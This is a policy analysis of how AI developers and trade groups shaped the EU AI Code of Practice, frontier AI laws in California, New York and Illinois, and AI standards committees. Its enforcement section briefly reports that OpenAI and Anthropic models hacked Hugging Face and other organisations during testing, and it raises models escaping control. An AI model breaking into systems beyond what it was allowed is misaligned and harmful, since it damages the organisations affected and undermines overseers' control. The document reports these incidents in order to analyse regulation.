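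Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, draws on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It reports that 15 of the companies invited to these workshops, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral and other European developers were also involved.

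About 350 other organisations could not attend the developers' workshops, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes. They took part in working groups and large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

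In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a company can influence the code without a majority if it can explain its objections directly to the drafters.

Holding separate workshops was reasonable because developers knew best which tests they could run and how long those tests took. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, because if a developer told the chairs that a test was impossible, an independent specialist who disagreed would not know to respond.

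The investigation has limits too. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, several of their sources were anonymous, and they published before the final text existed. The Commission did not reply to their questions before publication. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission later denied that technology companies had better access than others.

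Access seems to have narrowed further in the last stage of drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help run the process. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The think tank's paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

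Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of submissions can affect which arguments the drafters notice. There is no evidence that the consultants favoured developers in this work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

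In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. No outcome is publicly known. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing Ombudsman inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants.

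One of the three does concern the code. A member of the European Parliament complained that it excuses some developers from recording energy use that the Act requires them to record. The Commission answered that it could judge the code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The answer matters for safety too, although energy use is not a safety requirement. If the Commission is right, it cannot correct a single weak clause, so a company has more to gain from persuading the chairs.

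### How the text changed

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specified a level of security for the first time and spelled out the main duties under EU whistleblower law, according to the chairs' notes on changes since the first draft of November 2024. It also weakened the rules on publication by letting developers remove commercial secrets from their reports. The list of risks changed little. The first draft had been inconsistent about near misses, and the second encouraged developers to report them without requiring it.

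The chairs also tried to settle a dispute over outside evaluation. Developers said there were too few qualified evaluators and feared that requiring outside evaluation would amount to a licensing system. Other participants wanted mandatory tests before every release. The second draft required outside evaluation only in defined cases and let developers disagree with the evaluators' conclusions.

The table follows six items through the second draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

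| Item | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Second draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | The other four, plus a search for further systemic risks | Weaker |
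| Outside evaluation | Before release, if the model may add new risks or the developer lacks expertise | Before release, unless the model is as safe as one already available; free access for researchers afterwards | Much the same as the third draft | Largely unchanged before release; stronger afterwards |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | More detail on how to find incidents and what to report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger |
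| Security | A specified level, with measures such as encryption and background checks | Protection against well-resourced criminals and insiders, at a level defined by the research organisation RAND | Developers set their own goal, which must cover insiders and outside attackers other than states | Weaker |
| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, at companies with more than 50 employees | A ban on retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities | Non-retaliation is an example of a healthy "risk culture" | Weaker |
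| Publication | The safety framework and a report on each model, or similar documents, with some removals | Information the public needs to understand systemic risks, where this helps to assess or reduce them | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risks; none for models as safe as existing ones | Weaker |

The fixed deadlines for reporting incidents are the clearest gain, because a requirement to report without "undue delay" would have left room for argument in every case. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

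The security change is a loss. The third draft would have let an inspector compare a company's defences with an outside standard, but under the final text the inspector first has to decide whether the company's own goal is good enough.

Whistleblowers may lose less, because EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act even if the code does not. But many employees of frontier developers work in California and may not be able to rely on European employment protections. A firm promise in the code could have helped them.

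### What the companies asked for

In the best-documented request from named companies, Google and Microsoft both sent papers to member states asking, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The change appeared in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two rivals coordinated their positions, but both could instead have copied the text from a trade association.

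This case reaches the second level of proof but not the third, because the chairs had a legal reason to move discrimination out of the code anyway. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. The Act's high-risk rules address that danger more directly. But the Omnibus has since delayed those rules, so the change left a longer gap than the chairs could have foreseen.

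For other changes, the chairs gave the reason themselves:

- They let developers publish model cards, the technical summaries many already release, because developers said that full reports were too burdensome.
- They made the report on each model due at release, not before, because developers feared that an earlier deadline would suggest they needed approval.
- They dropped a check, due six months after release, on whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Developers in particular had complained about the paperwork.
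- They delayed the start of outside evaluation until November 2025, after participants said that there were too few evaluators.

The first three of these changes reach the third level of proof, at least for developers as a group. The notes do not name individual companies, and they attribute the fourth request only to "stakeholders". The notes also do not show that the changes were against the public interest. A shortage of evaluators was a practical problem, and a delay of a few months was a modest response. The dropped check is more worrying, because it would have shown whether companies kept their promises. In its place, developers had to update their reports after important changes.

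Developers did not get everything they wanted. Some participants had argued that outside evaluation should be entirely voluntary, but the chairs kept a requirement for it. The third draft also gave independent researchers free access for non-commercial work and cut their maximum wait before publishing a flaw from 60 days to 30.

Companies fought hardest over copyright, which has little to do with safety. A non-profit representative told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

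Civil society groups also objected to the loss of transparency. CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft required developers to publish little more than contact details for people seeking documentation on their models.

### Who signed

The drafters missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI were undecided about signing it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI then signed.

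The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice fits the evidence that copyright was a greater obstacle to signing than safety.

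In a confidential paper early in 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Its chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. The third draft and the final text contained significant changes, but in July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

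### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only encourage compliance. Wilson Sonsini describes how it received information from developers and discussed technical questions with them. The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

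An urgent case arose before the office could use those powers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Commission officials said that day that they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高. If he is right, the reporting system failed in the kind of case where regulators most needed it.

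Mätzler writes that the office's formal requests for information of 24 August included extra questions on safety duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The Commission has not said which developers received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the office treats signatories more leniently than Meta.

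On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the Act may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The code cannot settle this, because a voluntary text cannot extend the AI Office's legal powers. The steps made public so far are talks, requests and an investigation, with no fine or recall.

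### Whether wide signature was worth the concessions

A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials would concede "enough to get them to sign". On this view, the concessions were worthwhile, because a stricter code with three signatories might have changed less. Most of the leading Western developers have now accepted reporting deadlines and outside evaluation that the Act itself does not spell out, and the AI Office can judge them all against the same text.

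Nobody knows which of the chairs' concessions were necessary, because companies never had to decide whether to sign a code that included the clauses the chairs removed. Some would probably have signed a stricter text, since signing offered legal certainty and companies that refused would still have had to satisfy the AI Office. Anthropic already had a published safety framework and would have found much of the second draft familiar. Meta refused to sign even the weakened code.

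The charge that the code was diluted is therefore well founded for four of the six items, but not for incident reporting or outside evaluation. Three of the weakened items, namely published reports, whistleblower protection and a fixed security standard, would have made it easier for someone other than the developer to notice a failure. Because they were weakened, the AI Office has to find more of the problems itself. It appears to have learned of the first serious case from the company's blog.

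## Amendments to frontier AI laws in California and New York

American state legislatures publish each version of a bill, and some of the companies' letters are public, so readers can often see which company asked for a change and whether legislators made it. The record for the EU code is less precise because its chairs usually attributed a concession to developers as a group.

### What Anthropic changed in SB 1047

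Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, submit it to the state attorney general and be able to switch a model off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes in its seven-page letter. It mainly objected that the state could sue a company over its safety plan before anyone had been harmed, using standards that a new agency had yet to write. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their plans contained, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

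| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments | Effect on strictness |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator (the "Frontier Model Division") | No new division, but an existing agency took over some of its powers | Weaker checks |
| No lawsuits before harm, except over a missing plan, false statements or imminent danger | A narrower power to sue, though the attorney general could still seek court orders before harm | Weaker penalties |
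| Courts to consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding liability | Included | Clearer liability |
| No duty on cloud companies to check large customers | Duty kept | None |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No extension | None |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports about the safety plan | Broader protection kept | None |

The amendments also made two changes that Anthropic had asked for. They removed criminal penalties for perjury and set a $10 million threshold below which a modified model did not count as new.

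Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and that they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). His statement brings the case to the third level of proof, which is rare for a named frontier developer. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's own version. Anthropic thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

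Anthropic proposed another duty in place of the one it opposed, which fits the account of companies as sources of expertise better than the account of regulatory capture. It also argued, reasonably, that an agency with no experience of frontier models might require the wrong tests. But liability applies only after a disaster, and a company that has caused a billion dollars of damage may be unable to pay for it. A regulator with the power to act earlier could have prevented some of that harm.

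### The other developers and the veto

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has summarised their arguments:

- OpenAI said that duties such as outside evaluation and incident reporting would hold back innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. It also warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad and so endanger national security.
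- Google said that state oversight and evaluations before release could fragment regulation, and wanted California to follow federal efforts.
- Meta called the requirements too broad, especially risk assessments before release.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting.

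The first reason suggests that the bill covered too little, while the second suggests that it demanded too much. The second reason overstates what the bill required. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* points out that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having, publishing and following a safety policy.

The three companies got the result they wanted, which meets the second level of proof. Newsom's preference for rules based on risky uses also resembles the argument OpenAI and Google had made in Brussels. But he did not give the companies' opposition as his reason, and people outside the large developers had also opposed the bill, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom then asked to help develop a new approach.

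### How SB 53 differed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two bills.

| Aspect | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
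| What it obliges | A safety plan, reasonable care to avoid catastrophe, the ability to shut a model down, incident reports within 72 hours | A published safety framework that the company must follow, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent danger) |
| Who checks | The attorney general and a yearly outside auditor | The attorney general |
| What the penalty is | Civil penalties and court orders, with clearer liability for catastrophic harm | Up to $1 million per violation |
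| When it applies | Never, because of the veto | 1 January 2026 |

Large developers must also provide the state with summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on those risks have whistleblower protection.

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's 2024 letter than SB 1047 was. It leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company and punishes false statements and broken commitments. Its reporting deadline is 15 days, as Anthropic had requested. But it omits the liability rule at the centre of Anthropic's proposal. Wiener ended one message about the bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic had warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency without stronger incentives could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices".

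The $1 million maximum penalty is a weak incentive for a large developer. Anthropic's revenue in October 2025 was about $7 billion a year, so $1 million equalled roughly 75 minutes of its sales. At that revenue, the EU's maximum penalty for general-purpose models, 3 percent of turnover, would have been about $210 million.

### The audits that SB 53 lost

In July 2025, an Assembly committee amended the bill to require yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the change implemented a recommendation by the expert group Newsom had set up after his veto. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The committee approved the bill 9–0 despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over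 Tech Opposition* (2025).

The final law has no audit requirement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had already described the audits as part of an earlier version. Removing them weakened outside checks. The audits would not have started until 2030, a delay that already addressed the complaint that there were too few auditors. However, the reported objections were to the bill in general, so they do not show that a particular company requested this change.

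Another duty disappeared in early September. According to a summary by the California Legislature (2025), the 2 September text still required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The Legislature's summary of the 5 September text no longer mentioned this duty. Anthropic had opposed a similar duty more than a year earlier, but in a different bill, SB 1047.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after those amendments. The endorsement is good evidence that a frontier developer can support a binding duty on itself, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept a new burden, because it already published a safety framework. The law would place a greater burden on a rival that did not.

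### OpenAI's proposal on other regimes

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California avoid duplicating other rules. It proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had done both, so it would have met California's requirements almost automatically.

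The EU code was the stricter of the two alternatives. It requires outside evaluation of some models, which SB 53 does not, so accepting it in place of SB 53 could have preserved much of the protection. A federal testing agreement is voluntary, and its terms may be secret. If California had accepted one instead, the public could have lost the published framework and a way to check whether the developer had kept its promises.

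OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Signing the EU code does not exempt a company, but California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as the state's. This condition lets developers avoid duplicate reports without weakening the requirement, so it answers OpenAI's complaint better than the exemption the company proposed.

### The subpoenas to advocacy groups

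California Legislature records list Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53. While the bill was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time staff, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the subpoena public on 10 October 2025. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said he had received a similar demand.

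OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups criticising it, and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to be consistent with other rules.

Kwon's explanation is plausible for questions about money from Musk, since Encode had taken a position in the case. It is a weaker justification for demanding messages with legislators, because a group can lobby for a state bill without Musk's help. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly said that the company's conduct did not seem great. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 from passing, but they may discourage small groups from working on later bills, because answering a subpoena takes money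 and staff time.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before they passed it, and again after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The table compares the March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version passed that June, and the replacement that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026).

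| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Enacted, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same | No ban on release |
| Safety plan | Written, published and reviewed yearly | Same | Published framework on ten listed subjects, which the developer must follow |
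| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | No provision | No provision |
| Reporting time | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of training costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

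For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. The revenue test also narrowed the law's coverage. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on training but sells nothing would have had every duty in the June version. Under the enacted law, it has to publish basic information and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty for failing to.

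The enacted law keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires developers to report fewer incidents. The June bill covered the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the enacted law, developers must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal group stole a frontier model, the developer might have no duty to tell New York until someone was hurt, when a report would be less useful.

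Some changes made New York's law stricter. Large developers must send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The changes also created a specialist regulator, which neither the June bill nor California's law did. This new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules. Developers must pay for the office and disclose their main owners.

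### Who wanted New York to follow California

Hochul made the amendments a condition of signing the bill on 19 December 2025. She wrote in her memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm writes that the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with SB 53.

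Her criticism was fair when applied to the ban on releasing dangerous models, because the June bill did not say how a developer should decide when a risk became "unreasonable". The replacement is also much more specific about what a safety framework must cover. But vague wording does not explain the tenfold cut in penalties, which makes sense only as a way to match California or reduce the cost to companies.

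Companies and their associations had pressed for changes. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told Hochul that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy, and CCIA asked her to veto it. The Future of Life Institute links both groups to Google and Meta. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the industry lobbied.

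This evidence reaches the second level of proof for a lighter law, but not the third. The governor may have had her own reasons for wanting the two states' laws to match, especially as President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days earlier. The industry also did not get a complete match. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) notes that New York still requires reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

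The bill texts show that New York's bill no longer required audits by the June vote, so Hochul's amendments could not have removed them. Critics sometimes blame the final negotiation over those amendments for the loss. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, claims that New York first passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it under heavy industry influence.

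### Illinois adds outside audits

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that in April 2026 the two companies supported competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, a bill to require safety plans and incident reports and impose liability for serious harm to children.

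OpenAI said its approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable whatever their state of mind. SB 3444 could therefore have given the public less protection than ordinary law. It is the clearest case in these three states of a developer supporting such a bill.

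A month later, both companies testified for a different bill, SB 315. It follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly outside audit of large developers. The Senate passed it 52–5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state with such a law and the first to require the audits.

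The Illinois Senate's version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, a deadline that Anthropic said in 2024 would distract people from responding to an emergency.

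Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators amended SB 315 after requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, the nonprofit Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The changes postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could be an auditor, and required developers to file disclosures and pay fees. Anthropic therefore had some influence on the amendments as a whole, but the article does not say which ones the company requested. The delay weakened the law, while the clearer rules for auditors and money for enforcement strengthened it.

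A further change would have helped companies that let others download and modify their models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, the original developer would not have been responsible as a "frontier developer" for versions made by unrelated parties. The Senate passed the bill two days later without this provision.

Much of the opposition came from trade groups. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, said that audits would force firms with few lawyers to spend scarce capital on compliance. This objection to the audits is weak because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon also complained that Illinois had departed from a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. His complaint shows that at least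 part of the industry saw consistent state laws as a way to keep duties from growing.

TechNet, another trade group, argued that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established standards. The NYU centre replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop standards, and that auditors only have to check a company against its own framework. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer NBC News' questions about the bill, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. But WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the Chamber of Progress, which has Google as a partner, opposed it. A company can avoid taking a public position on a popular bill by letting its trade association oppose it.

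### Weaker than the drafts, stronger than no law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require less of developers than the earlier bills did. Neither makes developers liable for catastrophes, mandates outside audits or forbids the release of a dangerous model. The veto of SB 1047 also delayed by about a year California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework.

Both laws are still clear gains over having no law. A developer can now be fined for ignoring its own safety policy, must report serious incidents, and may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Companies helped to weaken the drafts, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 and both companies' support for SB 315 made it harder to argue that such duties were unworkable.

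Whether these laws improve safety will depend heavily on what companies put in their frameworks. The NYU centre criticises existing promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor in Illinois could not find that a company had broken this promise, because "may" does not commit the company to seeking any input.

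## Standards committees and the texts they write

Auditors need something more specific to check than a company's own promises, and technical standards can provide it. A standard can set, for example, how many test questions a chatbot must answer and how many it may get wrong. Companies employ many of the people who write these standards, so a company that failed to change a law may still influence what it must do to comply.

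### How a standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, but does not define what is acceptable. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe how a standard fills such a gap:

1. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write it.
2. Experts from the national standards bodies agree on a draft.
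3. The national bodies collect comments on the draft and later vote on the revised text.
4. The European body publishes the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A harmonised standard is written at the European Commission's request to provide a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators and courts presume a company following the standard complies with the part of the law it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation. Most firms would find this impractical, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

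JTC 21, the joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards for high-risk systems only. The code of practice serves a similar purpose for frontier models, so JTC 21 matters to a frontier developer mainly when the developer sells a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool.

China has mandatory national standards (numbered GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). Committees also issue technical documents, which rank below both, as Geopolitechs explained in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). The main safety text for chatbots, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, began as a technical document and is now a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding. But the CAC's 2023 measures require a security assessment of public services able to sway opinion and do not set out a method, which the TC260 text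 supplied. Geopolitechs, in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, places the text among the provisional documents that companies widely follow because regulators support them. A company that ignored it would risk being unable to open its chatbot to the public.

American guidance from NIST has less force. A developer breaks no federal law by ignoring the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, or its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of very capable models, which it published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. Such guidance becomes binding when a customer, such as a federal agency, writes it into a contract.

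State laws can also give NIST's work some legal effect. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's advice on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but lets them decide how far to follow each one.

### Who sits on the committees

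CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and by checking colleagues' posts and conference profiles. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

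More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it.

Experts draft the standards, but national standards bodies vote on them. A company with offices in several countries can join more than one of these bodies. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but may still influence a meeting by asking the right question at the right moment.

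Many companies also take part in Chinese committees. TC260's AI safety group met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The industry ministry set up a separate AI standards committee in late 2024. Its 41 members include staff of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as Feng reported in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*.

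*China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the Chinese system "enterprise-led and state-guided". Companies and research institutes do most of the drafting. An institute under the industry ministry runs TC260's secretariat, and the state decides what to adopt and publish.

China is more open than the EU about who drafted a standard. The preface to its 2025 standard on generative AI names 41 drafting organisations, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Twenty-three of them, or 56 percent, are companies, almost the same share as Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21. The companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek and Ant Group, but not Tencent or ByteDance. The other organisations are universities, research institutes and state bodies,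 including a research institute of the police ministry. The list has no consumer groups or trade unions.

NIST writes its own guidance and has no committee of this kind for frontier models. It gets research and advice from a consortium it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as universities and civil society groups.

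The White House can also change NIST's priorities. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had dropped references to AI safety from its new agreement with consortium members and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Both came after a change of president, as one would expect under the state-direction account.

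### What membership counts leave out

The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of JTC 21's membership. In early 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. A year later it told the European Ombudsman that, according to an internal questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

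Both counts could be roughly right. The 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted were only part of the committee, which had more than 200 experts according to the Commission and more than 300 according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Industry's share also depends on how a researcher classifies consultants. It would fall from 55 to 38 percent if all 24 consultants in the sample counted as independents. Some consultants may be independent, but others represent clients whom they do not have to name.

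Even an accurate count of committee members would not show who does the work. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the subject and at most five write the text. Another expert heard people from seven countries give very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Companies can also offer an existing internal policy as a first draft, which may influence the text more than an extra seat would.

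Large companies do not hold all the important positions, however. An organisation for small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the one on inclusiveness.

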